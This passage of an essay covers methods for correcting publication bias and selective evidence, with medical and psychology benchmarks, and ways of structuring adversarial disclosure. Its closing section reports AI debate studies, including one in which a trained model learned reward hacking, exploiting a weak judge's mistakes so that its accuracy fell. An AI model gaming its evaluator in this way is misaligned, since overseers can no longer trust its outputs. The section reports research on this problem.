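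Andrews and Kasy used 18 economics experiments to estimate how likely insignificant results were to appear, relative to significant ones. They estimated 2.9% using the replications and 3.8% using only the original results, with standard errors of 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points, so the true figure could be several times higher. The replicators had chosen the most important significant finding from each paper, so these estimates reflect selection for replication as well as for publication. After the correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with two before.

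The method estimated from 73 psychology studies that results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 were about a fifth as likely as significant results to appear, and those with p-values above 0.10 less than a hundredth as likely. A judge that used one weight for all insignificant results would miss this difference.

### Regression on the standard error

A simpler method avoids modelling the reporting probabilities. Stanley and Doucouliagos, in *Meta-Regression Approximations to Reduce Publication Selection Bias*, start from the average of significant results, which equals the true effect plus the standard error times a factor that depends on both the true effect and the standard error. Very precise studies of a real effect are nearly always significant, so selection barely changes their average. The analyst can therefore fit a curve to the results plotted against their standard errors and use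 its value at a standard error of zero to estimate the true effect.

The right curve depends on the true effect, which is the quantity being estimated. If the true effect is zero, the factor is constant and the curve is a straight line. Fitting this line is called the precision-effect test (PET). If there is a real effect, the curve starts flat and bends upwards, and the squared standard error fits it better than the standard error does. Fitting the curve this way is called the precision-effect estimate with standard errors (PEESE). Both methods give precise studies more weight.

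Suppose the true effect is again 0.2, the judge sees only significant results, and the studies' standard errors take four different values.

| Standard error | Average shown result |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.203 |
| 0.1 | 0.277 |
| 0.2 | 0.499 |
| 0.4 | 0.962 |

With these four averages, PET gives 0.10 and PEESE gives 0.20. PEESE's accuracy here is partly luck and would change with other standard errors. If the true effect were zero, PET would be exactly right and PEESE would give 0.12. Analysts usually run PET first and switch to PEESE only if PET shows an effect, so a mistake at the first stage carries over into the estimate.

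Like the test for funnel asymmetry, the method works only if studies differ in precision and their true effects don't depend on precision. Andrews and Kasy accept such regressions as a test for selection but warn against treating the coefficients as corrected effects, because the true relationship is generally curved.

### Averaging over models

These methods can disagree, which gives an advocate something else to select. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, note that researchers can choose whichever correction leads to the conclusion they want. Their method, RoBMA, fits many models and averages them. A model's weight is

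$$P(\text{model}\mid\text{data})=\frac{P(\text{model})\,P(\text{data}\mid\text{model})}{\sum_{m}P(m)\,P(\text{data}\mid m)}$$

so models that predicted the data well count for more. The full version has 36 models, according to *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026). They combine an effect or none, variation between studies or none, and nine accounts of selection: no selection, six weight functions, PET and PEESE. Applied to experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events, the models without selection found overwhelming evidence for the effect. With all nine accounts included, the evidence largely disappeared.

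The average includes only the 36 models in the set. If none of them describes how an advocate selects evidence, the most weight will go to whichever wrong model fits best.

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight function | Reporting depends on the p-value, in steps | Results and standard errors, with several results in each band |
| Copas model | Reporting depends on precision and, separately, on the result | Results and standard errors; usually some assumed parameters |
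| Andrews and Kasy, replications | Only the original result affects reporting | Replications that appear whatever they find |
| Andrews and Kasy, published results only | True effects are unrelated to precision | Results with varied standard errors |
| PET-PEESE | True effects are unrelated to precision | Results with varied standard errors |
| RoBMA | At least one model in the set is roughly right | Results, standard errors and prior probabilities |

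All of these methods model a filter on finished results. They apply when a researcher runs independent analyses and submits only the significant ones, but many kinds of p-hacking change the results themselves and need a different model.

### When the rule cannot be estimated

No method will estimate the reporting probabilities precisely from a handful of results. McShane and colleagues think selection models are in any case more useful for exploring a range of assumptions than for producing one corrected number.

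One approach is to assume how many times more likely favourable significant results are to appear than other results, and to weight the other results by that ratio. If the ratio is three, each of the other results counts three times. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) considers the limit where the ratio is infinite. The other results then receive all the weight, so the analyst discards every favourable significant result and pools the rest.

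In the worked example with the looser rule, weighting the other results by ten recovers 0.20 exactly. Using only those results gives 0.14, which is too low, as expected of a worst-case estimate. Mathur applies the method to 99 trials of lumbar puncture that compared atraumatic needles, which are meant to cause less injury, with conventional ones. Atraumatic needles halved the risk of headache in the full analysis and still cut it by 29% in the 68 trials without a favourable significant result. For a group of cancer drugs, an 18% reduction in the hazard of progression or death became a 3% increase under the same restriction. This doesn't show that the drugs fail, because real selection is rarely as extreme as in the worst case.

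This method fails if an advocate shows only favourable items, because nothing remains to analyse. It also assumes that selection doesn't favour the better-looking results among those that remain, which may be false when an advocate picks them. In the running example, a judge that saw four favourable items and one unfavourable could keep only the unfavourable one and arrive at a supposed worst-case probability of 0.40, far above the correct figure of 0.008.

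Luskova and colleagues show how much the answers can differ for a single set of data, their 291 estimates of pandemic learning loss. Learning loss is measured here in standard deviations of test scores, and pupils normally gain about 0.40 standard deviations in a school year.

| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| No correction | −0.140 |
| PEESE | −0.245 |
| Three-parameter weight function | −0.123 |
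| RoBMA | −0.118 |
| Significant losses assumed four times as likely to appear | −0.068 |
| Significant losses discarded | +0.021 |

They also calculated how strong selection would have to be to remove the effect. Significant losses would need to be about 30 times as likely to appear as other results to bring the estimate to zero, and about eight times as likely for the confidence interval to reach zero. A reader who finds a ratio of eight implausible can accept that there was a loss without choosing between the corrections.

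Another approach limits the error using only the fraction of studies that appeared. Copas and Jackson proved in 2004 that if a fraction *p* of all studies appears, the bias in the pooled estimate is at most

$$\frac{\sum 1/\sigma_i}{\sum 1/\sigma_i^2}\times\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}{p}$$

where σᵢ combines a study's standard error with the variation between studies. In the worked example with only significant results, *p* is 0.169 and the bound is 0.299, which is exactly the bias. With the looser rule, *p* is 0.252 and the bound is 0.253, compared with a true bias of 0.18.

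Hu and colleagues reuse one of Copas and Jackson's examples, 14 trials of corticosteroids given to prevent deaths among premature babies. The pooled log odds ratio is −0.48, which means fewer deaths with treatment. Based on the precisions they list, the bound reaches zero when about 27% of trials have been published, so about 38 trials would have to be unpublished before selection could explain the whole benefit.

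This conclusion depends on the assumption that imprecise studies are never more likely to be published than precise ones. Selection for significance can break that assumption. If the true effect points the wrong way, a precise study will almost never produce a significant favourable result, while an imprecise one may do so by luck. Hu and colleagues therefore allow the chance of publication to rise with the standard error for true effects on one side of a cutoff and fall with it on the other. The new bound has no simple formula, so they simulate possible results, treat the publication probability of each as an unknown, and search numerically for the largest bias that satisfies the constraints. They then use the wider of this bound and the original one.

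The original bound often failed in some of the simulations. In one setting with selection based on significance and 70% of studies published, the actual bias exceeded it 91% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the extended bound. When only 10% of studies were published, the extended bound also failed 49% of the time. The extended bound was mostly one to three times as wide as the original, and almost four times as wide in some settings. Both bounds also treat the variation between studies as known, although analysts have to estimate it from the selected results. A designer should therefore try several values for that variation and not treat either bound as a guarantee.

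### A procedure for a judge

The same correction could be applied to a judge's verdict. This is a proposal, since a limited search found no published test of these models on a judge trained on random evidence and shown an advocate's selection. The steps would be:

1. *Score the items.* Show the judge each item alone and record the factor by which it changes the odds. The judge's training must have included sets of one item, or these scores will contain coverage error.
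2. *Find out what whole pools contain.* Use random evidence from settled cases to record how often each score occurs when the claim is true and when it is false.
3. *Estimate the reporting probabilities.* Collect cases in which an audit, a court order or a complete log later opened the pool. For each band of scores, divide the number of items the advocate showed by the number in the pool.
4. *Recompute the verdict.* Let *A* be the average reporting probability of an item, calculated from steps 2 and 3 separately for true and false claims. For *n* items that are independent given the truth, multiply the judge's odds by (*A*_false/*A*_true)ⁿ.
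5. *Report a range.* Repeat the calculation for every set of reporting probabilities that the opened cases make plausible.

Step 2 gives the judge's designer an advantage over most meta-analysts, who never see a random sample of results. Dan, Nakano and Hoshino (2026), in *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence*, show how outside information can help correct for selective publication. They use data on untreated patients to identify which trials tend to be published, and registries to estimate the overall share published. In a test on antidepressants, their estimate from published trials alone was 0.22, close to the 0.25 found when unpublished trials were included.

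In the running example, 30 opened cases would contain about 300 favourable items and 300 unfavourable ones. The advocate who shows at most five favourable items would have shown about 149 of the favourable items and one of the unfavourable ones, so an unfavourable item is 0.7% as likely to be shown as a favourable one. When the judge sees five favourable items, the correction lowers its probability from 0.884 to 0.507, close to the correct 0.513. The count of one unfavourable item is very uncertain, but allowing for this gives a range of only 0.50 to 0.54.

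The correction does much worse when the advocate shows four favourable items and one unfavourable. It lowers the probability from 0.771 to 0.31, when the correct figure is 0.008. The selection models above treat the decision to show or withhold an item as depending on that item alone, but this advocate shows an unfavourable item only when no favourable ones are left. An item-by-item model can't represent that rule, however many opened cases the designer has.

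For this reason I would replace step 4 with a simulation whenever the archive contains whole pools. The designer takes the pools from settled cases, applies the rule the advocate appears to follow, and counts how often true and false claims produce a set like the one the judge saw. The designer then multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two frequencies. With the right rule and enough pools, this gives 0.513 for five favourable items and 0.008 for the mixed set. The simulation needs no retraining, so the designer can run it again under other rules, such as deliberately including one weak unfavourable item.

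If no pools have ever been opened, the designer can still report how strong the selection would have to be to change the verdict. Suppose the decision requires a probability of at least 0.7. Under the item-by-item model, five favourable items meet that standard only if the advocate was less than about four times as likely to show a favourable item as an unfavourable one. Someone who knows the advocate may be able to judge whether that is credible, even if nobody can estimate the ratio.

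## Checking whether the correction works

A corrected estimate can look precise and still be wrong, and the selected evidence alone isn't enough to detect the error. Checking it requires either examining the whole pool the evidence was selected from or collecting new evidence and reporting it whatever the result. Researchers have done both in medicine and psychology, with mixed results.

### The antidepressant trials

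Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and analyse the results by the methods they specified beforehand. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's files to recover the whole pool for 12 antidepressants, 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

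The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials looked positive, or 94%. All but one of the trials the FDA judged positive were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, three were published as not positive, and 11 were published in a form that, in Turner and colleagues' opinion, conveyed a positive result. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so publication inflated the effect by 32%.

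Missing trials explain only part of the inflation. On the FDA's figures, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving trials out raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the journals' versions of the remaining trials raised it again to 0.41. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* separates the two effects in the same way. In the 11 misleading articles, the planned main outcome was not significant. Nine articles omitted it and two put a more favourable result first. A selection model corrects for missing results on the assumption that the published ones are accurate, so at best it can remove the rise from 0.31 to 0.37.

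*Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* (2021) compares several corrected estimates from the published trials with an estimate from all the trials.

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Published trials, no correction | 0.409 |
| Copas model, given the true share of trials published | 0.373 |
| Two one-parameter selection models | 0.355 and 0.357 |
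| Four models that also use the unpublished trials' sample sizes | 0.330 to 0.339 |
| All trials | 0.344 |

Every correction moved the estimate in the right direction. But the Copas model removed only about half of the excess, and its 95% interval, from 0.356 to 0.405, does not include the benchmark. The benchmark is itself well above Turner and colleagues' 0.31, apparently because it keeps the journals' versions of the published trials. A model could therefore match the benchmark exactly without correcting the inflation from rewritten results.

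Estimating each drug separately is a harder test. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, applied a regression on the standard error and a selection model to the published trials. Their uncorrected estimates for the 12 drugs differed from the FDA-based ones by 0.11 on average. The selection model reduced this difference to 0.04, while the regression increased it to 0.15.

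The regression probably failed because it relies on small studies showing larger effects. The published and unpublished trials here were about the same size, with medians of 153 and 146 patients, and Trinquart and colleagues saw no clear asymmetry in the funnel plots. Dan and colleagues found the same weakness in another collection of antidepressant trials. The effect there was 0.25 with the unpublished trials and 0.31 without them. PET gave 0.03, and a method based on the p-curve gave 0.35.

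Journals had published all the trials of fluoxetine (Prozac), so the drug shows what a correction can do when no trials are missing. The FDA-based estimate was 0.256 and the published one was 0.271. The selection model lowered the published estimate to 0.215, and the regression lowered it to 0.004, which would suggest that the drug is useless. Even the selection model's good average is somewhat suspect. The model assumes that a trial with an 80% chance of publication overstates the true effect by a factor of 1/0.8, so it shrinks every estimate, selected or not. Any method that always shrinks estimates will look good on a literature already known to be inflated.

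A fairer test also includes evidence that nobody selected. The test for selection in *Testing for publication bias in meta-analysis under Copas selection model* (2020) passes this check on Turner and colleagues' data, with a p-value below 0.01 for the published trials and 0.24 for the full set. Dan and colleagues' correction also barely changed the estimate from a complete set (0.246 against a benchmark of 0.248), although for that run they relaxed the part of the model that fixes the share of trials published. Trials of antipsychotic drugs would make another useful test because, according to *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, journals had published 20 of 24 and the published effect was only slightly too high.

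The selection rule can also change after someone has measured it. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 were published as negative, and selective publication inflated the effect size from 0.24 to 0.29. Subtracting the older drugs' inflation of 0.10 would have given 0.19, which is 0.05 too low, while the uncorrected figure was 0.05 too high.

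### Comparisons with replications

Few fields have anything like the FDA's files, so psychologists have compared published literatures with large replications, in which many laboratories follow one protocol, register it in advance and report the result whatever it is. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, found 15 topics with both a meta-analysis and such a replication. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect in 12 of the 15, and on average the meta-analytic effects were nearly three times as large as the replication effects. PET-PEESE, trim-and-fill (which adds imaginary studies to make the funnel plot symmetrical) and a three-parameter selection model did little to close the gap.

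The two methods may measure different effects, which could account for some of what looks like a clear failure. A meta-analysis averages over many populations and procedures, while a replication usually tests one procedure. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, give an example from research on whether babies prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with them. The babies in the published studies were 144 days old on average, and 8% of the estimates came from tests in a language that wasn't the babies' own. In the replication, the figures were 286 days and 56%. A correction that made the two results agree exactly might therefore remove a real difference. But such differences could make the replication result either larger or smaller, and nearly all the gaps Kvarven and colleagues found went in one direction. Selection is the more likely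 explanation for most of the excess, though its exact share is unknown.

Li and colleagues tried to forecast the result at each site of two infant replications: the study of speech, and a test of whether babies prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them. The replications had already taken place, but the first author made the forecasts before seeing the results. For the corrected forecasts, they assumed that significant results in the expected direction were 4.7 times as likely to be published as other results, a ratio estimated from a database of developmental psychology. They also adjusted some forecasts for features of the study, such as the babies' age.

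| Replication | Forecast | Average error | Sites where the forecast was too high | Results inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Uncorrected | 0.42 | 89.4% | 100% |
| Speech | Corrected | 0.28 | 52.9% | 99.0% |
| Speech | Study features, uncorrected | 0.61 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Speech | Study features, corrected | 0.49 | 76.9% | 95.2% |
| Helpers | Uncorrected | 0.82 | 60.6% | 84.8% |
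| Helpers | Corrected | 0.81 | 54.5% | 84.8% |
| Helpers | Study features, uncorrected | 0.79 | 57.6% | 84.8% |
| Helpers | Study features, corrected | 0.79 | 51.5% | 87.9% |

Correction helped a great deal with speech and very little with helpers, where the sites varied more than any model predicted. Coverage alone is a weak test. The uncorrected forecast for speech was too high at nine sites in ten, but its interval was 2.7 standard deviations wide and so contained every result.

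The source of the ratio mattered more than I expected. When Li and colleagues fitted a selection model to the published speech studies and estimated the ratio from the same data, the estimate rose from 0.69 to 0.92, while the replication found about 0.35. Borrowing a ratio from related literatures worked better than estimating one from the 51 results themselves. This gives some support for using opened pools from similar cases when a judge's own case has too little data.

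Simulations allow a cleaner comparison because the true effect is known, but the results depend heavily on what information the correction is given. Li and colleagues simulated 81 scenarios. Under strong selection, the uncorrected forecasts were too high for more than 70% of replications, and the corrected ones for less than 55%. Coverage of the uncorrected intervals was also more than ten percentage points below the intended 95%, while coverage of the corrected ones was closer to it. However, the corrected models received the true selection ratio, which a real analyst never has. Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*, compared methods that used only the simulated results. No method did well in all conditions, and the best choice depended on things an analyst can't observe, such as how common questionable research practices were.

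### When researchers change the results

Luskova and colleagues explain that p-hacking can distort the estimate, its standard error or both. A model that allows only for missing results can't correct these distortions.

The size of the damage depends on how far each attempt moves the p-value. Running a whole experiment again can change it a lot. Dropping an outlier or moving a cutoff usually changes it a little. Take the worked example from the previous section, with a true effect of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.2, and suppose researchers p-hack in one of two ways. In the first, anyone with a *z* value between 1.5 and 1.96 adjusts the estimate until it just reaches 1.96. In the second, anyone without a significant result repeats the study once and reports the better result. The average published result is then:

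| Other results appear, compared with significant ones | No p-hacking | Small adjustments | One repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.499 | 0.450 | 0.499 |
| A tenth as often | 0.380 | 0.386 | 0.449 |
| Half as often | 0.243 | 0.264 | 0.356 |

Repeating the study never reduces the bias. Small adjustments to the estimate increase the bias when selection is weak and reduce it when selection is total. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) proves that this pattern holds generally. In its model, a researcher who knows how strongly journals prefer significant results can spend resources to draw a new estimate, adjust the current one, or do both.

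New draws make it easier to discard insignificant results, so they usually add to the bias from selective publication. They add no bias if journals' preference for significant results is too weak to make new draws worthwhile, or if journals publish only significant results, because the insignificant ones would have gone unpublished anyway.

Small adjustments have two opposing effects on the published average. They raise it by turning insignificant results into significant ones. But they also lower it, because the adjusted results land exactly on the significance threshold and are therefore the smallest of the significant results. When journals publish almost nothing but significant results, only the second effect remains.

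Cai, Pernoud and Xu also estimate both effects in real literatures. For behavioural nudges, such as changing the default option on a form, the average published effect is 0.531. They estimate that it would have been 0.959 with selective publication and no p-hacking, and that the true average is 0.171, so p-hacking removed 54% of the bias. In studies of how development aid affects economic growth, they estimate that p-hacking increased the bias by 27%. These percentages are less certain than the theorems because they rest on strong assumptions, including normally distributed true effects and at most one new draw per study, and no one can check them against the same literature without p-hacking.

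Small adjustments can ruin a correction even while they reduce the bias. In the first row of the table, they bring the average from 0.499 to 0.450, closer to the true 0.2. But under a selection model that assumes honest results, even a true effect of zero would produce an average of 0.468, so the model's estimate from 0.450 is about −0.19, which has the wrong sign. The corrected estimate is too high when researchers repeat studies and other results appear a tenth as often. A model with the right ratio then turns an average of 0.449 into an estimate of about 0.28. An analyst who sees only the published results may not know whether the corrected estimate is too low or too high.

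### Many corrections of one dataset

Without an opened pool or a replication, the analyst can only compare the corrections with one another. Luskova and colleagues give four estimates of learning loss during the COVID-19 pandemic beyond those listed in the previous section. The uncorrected average is −0.140 standard deviations.

| Method | Estimate | Loss compared with −0.140 |
|---|---|---|
| PET | −0.271 | 0.131 larger |
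| PEESE | −0.245 | 0.105 larger |
| Significant losses four times as likely to appear, one common effect | −0.206 | 0.066 larger |
| Three-parameter selection model | −0.123 | 0.017 smaller |
| MAIVE | −0.119 | 0.021 smaller |
| RoBMA | −0.118 | 0.022 smaller |
| Significant losses four times as likely to appear, varying effects | −0.068 | 0.072 smaller |
| Right-truncated meta-analysis | −0.039 | 0.101 smaller |
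| Significant losses discarded | +0.021 | No loss |

MAIVE replaces each reported standard error with one predicted from the sample size, which researchers can't easily manipulate. Right-truncated meta-analysis accounts for p-hacking by fitting its model only to the results that did not show a significant loss. Where the estimates show a loss, it ranges from a tenth to two thirds of a school year.

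Some of this disagreement comes from how the studies are weighted rather than from selection. If the uncorrected estimates are weighted by their precision, a few enormous studies dominate and the average is −0.245, the same as the PEESE estimate. PEESE therefore seems to have corrected nothing here, and its distance from −0.140 comes from the weights. The two versions of the fourfold ratio differ mainly for the same reason. Before comparing corrections, it helps to compare the uncorrected averages they start from.

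Luskova and colleagues prefer RoBMA and MAIVE, which make different assumptions but both estimate a loss of about 0.12. They give less weight to the right-truncated estimate because its model fits part of the data poorly. This is reasonable, but agreement between two of nine methods is modest evidence when there is no outside benchmark.

Two further estimates that Luskova and colleagues also cite as support, −0.097 and −0.111, look mistaken. Both start from −0.068 and assume that the studies with significant losses are more biased than the others. If the bias exaggerates the loss, removing it should bring the estimate closer to zero, but both figures are further from zero than −0.068. Luskova and colleagues seem to have subtracted a positive bias from negative estimates. With the sign reversed, I get about −0.04 and −0.02, which are much closer to the right-truncated result they discount.

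### Checks for a judge

A designer can test a correction to a judge's verdicts on opened pools that were not used to build it. Dan and colleagues set a good standard by removing the unpublished trials from every step of the estimate before comparing it with the full set. The designer should hold out whole cases, because items from one case share a true answer. Holding out the most recent cases and at least one advocate entirely would also help show whether the correction still works when the selection rule changes, as it did between older and newer antidepressants. Pools opened by a court order or after a complaint probably involve unusually heavy selection, so a correction tuned on them may be too strong for ordinary cases.

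In the running example, the correct probability after an advocate shows five favourable items is 0.513. If a correction wrongly gives 0.60, the designer needs about 250 held-out cases of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. With only 30, the test would catch little except large errors, such as the naive judge's 0.884.

The designer should run several corrections on the same held-out cases and choose between them before seeing any new verdict, since choosing afterwards is another opportunity for selection. If the corrections disagree on a new case and the opened pools don't favour one of them, the designer should report the whole range. A correction should also be able to give no answer. Dan and colleagues' method depends on a link between untreated patients' outcomes and the size of the reported effect, and they measure the strength of this link before correcting anything.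 For one measure of sleep quality the link was too weak, so they reported no corrected effect.

Designers are most likely to skip the check on evidence that nobody selected. Suppose a designer applies the item-by-item correction from the previous section to every set of five items, regardless of how the set was chosen. One way to score the resulting probabilities is by their average squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

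| Judge | Random evidence | Advocate's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.207 | 0.390 |
| Corrected | 0.337 | 0.245 |

When an advocate selects the evidence, the correction improves the judge's score, but only to about the level of a judge that knows nothing. On random evidence, it makes a useful judge worse than one that knows nothing, and the judge then gives an average probability of 0.16 to claims that are true half the time. Applying the correction to everything improves the overall score only if advocates supply more than about 47% of the evidence. A designer who doesn't know that share can estimate it from a random sample of opened cases, or apply the correction only to sources that have been shown to select their evidence.

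## Changing the rules for who shows what

A correction can't recover the information that selection removed, but a designer who controls the proceedings can also let an opponent reply, make the advocate reveal the pool, take the choice of items away from the advocate, or keep some items from the judge.

### Opposed advocates

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition between interested parties, commonly believed to bring out all the relevant facts, is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated judge, and that a sophisticated, well-informed judge may not need it. According to *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001), competition does protect an unsophisticated judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because when the judge is about to decide wrongly, one party would gain from the right decision and can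 show the facts that support it. But two drug companies arguing over whose drug works better may both want to hide a side effect that the drugs share.

Froeb and Kobayashi extended the idea to a jury that is biased as well as naive, and to evidence that costs money. Botelho describes their model as a coin-flipping experiment. The defendant's liability is a number *p*, the chance that a flip lands heads. Both sides know *p*, pay for each flip, show the flips that favour them and hide the rest. The jury treats the flips it sees as a random sample and adds them to a prior opinion, which works like *a* heads and *b* tails it has already seen. If the plaintiff shows *h* heads and the defendant *t* tails, the jury's estimate is

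$$\hat p=\frac{a+h}{N},\qquad N=a+b+h+t$$

A short calculation shows why this naive jury can still get the right answer. Suppose the award is *J* times the estimate and each flip costs *c*. The plaintiff needs 1/*p* flips on average to get a head, so a head costs *c*/*p*, while a tail costs the defendant *c*/(1 − *p*). Each side stops when another item would cost more than it gains. If we ignore the fact that items come in whole numbers, this means

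$$J\,\frac{b+t}{N^2}=\frac{c}{p},\qquad J\,\frac{a+h}{N^2}=\frac{c}{1-p}$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives (*a* + *h*)/(*b* + *t*) = *p*/(1 − *p*), so the jury's estimate is exactly *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.6, *J* is 125 times the cost of a flip, and the jury starts out as if it had seen ten heads and two tails, an estimate of 0.83. The plaintiff then shows eight heads and the defendant ten tails, so the jury counts 18 heads and 12 tails and arrives at 0.6. The jury's initial bias made further heads less valuable to the plaintiff and tails more valuable to the defendant, so what the two sides showed cancelled the bias.

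The result depends on the side with the stronger case getting favourable evidence more cheaply. Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, expects the same tendency in real trials. The result also requires both sides to have equal costs per flip. If the plaintiff pays half as much per flip as the defendant, the jury's odds double, and its estimate in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The parties' efforts also cancel only some forms of bias. If the jury counts every head twice, for example, its odds still end up doubled. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino reached a similar conclusion in 2000, and that competition can make such a bias worse. Finally, both sides must find it worthwhile to produce evidence. If the stakes are low or the jury's prior opinion is very strong, one side may show nothing, and the estimate stays wrong.

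In the running example, evidence costs nothing, so only the size of the pool and any limit on what each side may show can reveal which side has more of it. The table gives the results for a naive judge, who tosses a coin if both sides show the same number of items. A typical true claim has 12 favourable items and eight unfavourable ones.

| Most items each side may show | Shown from a 12–8 pool | Naive judge's probability for that pool | Correct verdicts over all claims |
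|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 52.5% |
| 8 | 8 and 8 | 0.50 | 69.7% |
| 10 | 10 and 8 | 0.69 | 81.4% |
| No limit | 12 and 8 | 0.84 | 81.4% |

If each side can show at most five items, both sides show five in about 95% of cases, and the judge learns nothing from them. The judge sees up to ten items but is still less accurate than with five random ones, which give 68.3% accuracy. Raising the limit to half the pool restores all the lost accuracy, because the side with fewer items then runs out first. The judge's probability is still too cautious, but a judge who knows the pool size can correct it.

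A judge with little time may be unable to read half the pool. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* instead proposes fixing the prominence of each item before anyone knows what it contains. Two opposed advocates each control some of the items. An advocate may withhold an item, but loses that item's share of attention and can't transfer it to a better one.

In the paper's example, a fifth of the observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and the other a low one. If each fills half the display, the judge sees equal numbers of 9s and 4s and gets an average of 6.5. Under the paper's rule, the first advocate can use only a fifth of its places and the second can use four fifths, so the judge sees one 9 for every four 4s and gets an average of 5.

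The same rule works in the running example. Suppose a moderator picks ten of the 20 items at random and gives five to each advocate to show or withhold. The verdict is the same as if the judge had seen all ten items, whether or not the claim is true, because each item an advocate withholds moves the balance as much as the other side would have gained from showing it. Accuracy is 73.3%, compared with 52.5% when each advocate picks five items from the whole pool.

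This protection makes the estimate less precise. For large pools with equal shares of attention, the paper finds that the estimate's variance is higher than under full disclosure, by an amount that depends on how unevenly observations are spread around the truth. In the example with 9s and 4s, its formula gives 36% more variance. The rule also fails if advocates can substitute new items or move unused attention to stronger ones. When they can move all of it, each advocate shows only their most extreme evidence, and in large pools drawn from the same fixed range, the average no longer depends on the truth.

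Opposition between the parties can also produce bias after all the evidence is in. *Adversarial decision-making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) studies a court that chooses between two interpretations of the same evidence, one from each side. A side that proposes a more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains more if it does. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits the evidence better, both sides propose the one that fits best. If the court makes mistakes, both sides exaggerate, and the average decision can favour the side whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. This bias shrinks as the evidence grows or the court improves.

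Even in theory, neither opposed advocates nor a neutral investigator always gives the better estimate. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) showed this in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* by comparing an estimate based on each side's most favourable item with the average of a neutral sample. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites some models in which competition increases disclosure and others in which it reduces it.

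### Debate in practice

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) directly compares debate with one-sided argument. In the study, 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, while in others a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. The models had reference sources and could answer the judge's questions, so they chose their words as well as their evidence.

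Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When we group the paper's results by whether the single adviser was right, we find two opposite effects that the average hides.

| Who advised the judge | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed debaters | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser, right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
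| One adviser, wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Debate reduced both the harm from a wrong adviser and the benefit of a right one. If people respond to advisers as they did here, a single adviser who is right more than about 70% of the time would lead to better verdicts than a debate. Debate therefore makes most sense when nobody can tell whether to trust the adviser.

People's stated confidence was also more accurate after debates, with an average squared error of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after a single adviser. The single-adviser figure is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Debate beat a single adviser by 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and by 4.7 among sceptics, but this difference could be due to chance.

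Rahman and colleagues also used language models as judges. After debates, models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for models without such a role. The improvement over human judges therefore depended on how the designer set up the model.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind tested debate as a way to train models. A model called Alice solved mathematics problems and was rewarded according to how often a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. In the debate version, a critic called Bob also read the solution and argued against it, and received more reward when the judge sided with Bob. The same underlying model played both Alice and Bob. Training did not use the true answers, so the researchers could use them to measure how well it worked.

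Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. The judge accepted more and more answers while fewer of them were correct. With Bob, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

| How Alice was trained | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Staying near the peak may matter more than the extra two percentage points, because a designer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training. But some of that stability may come from slower learning, since the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions.

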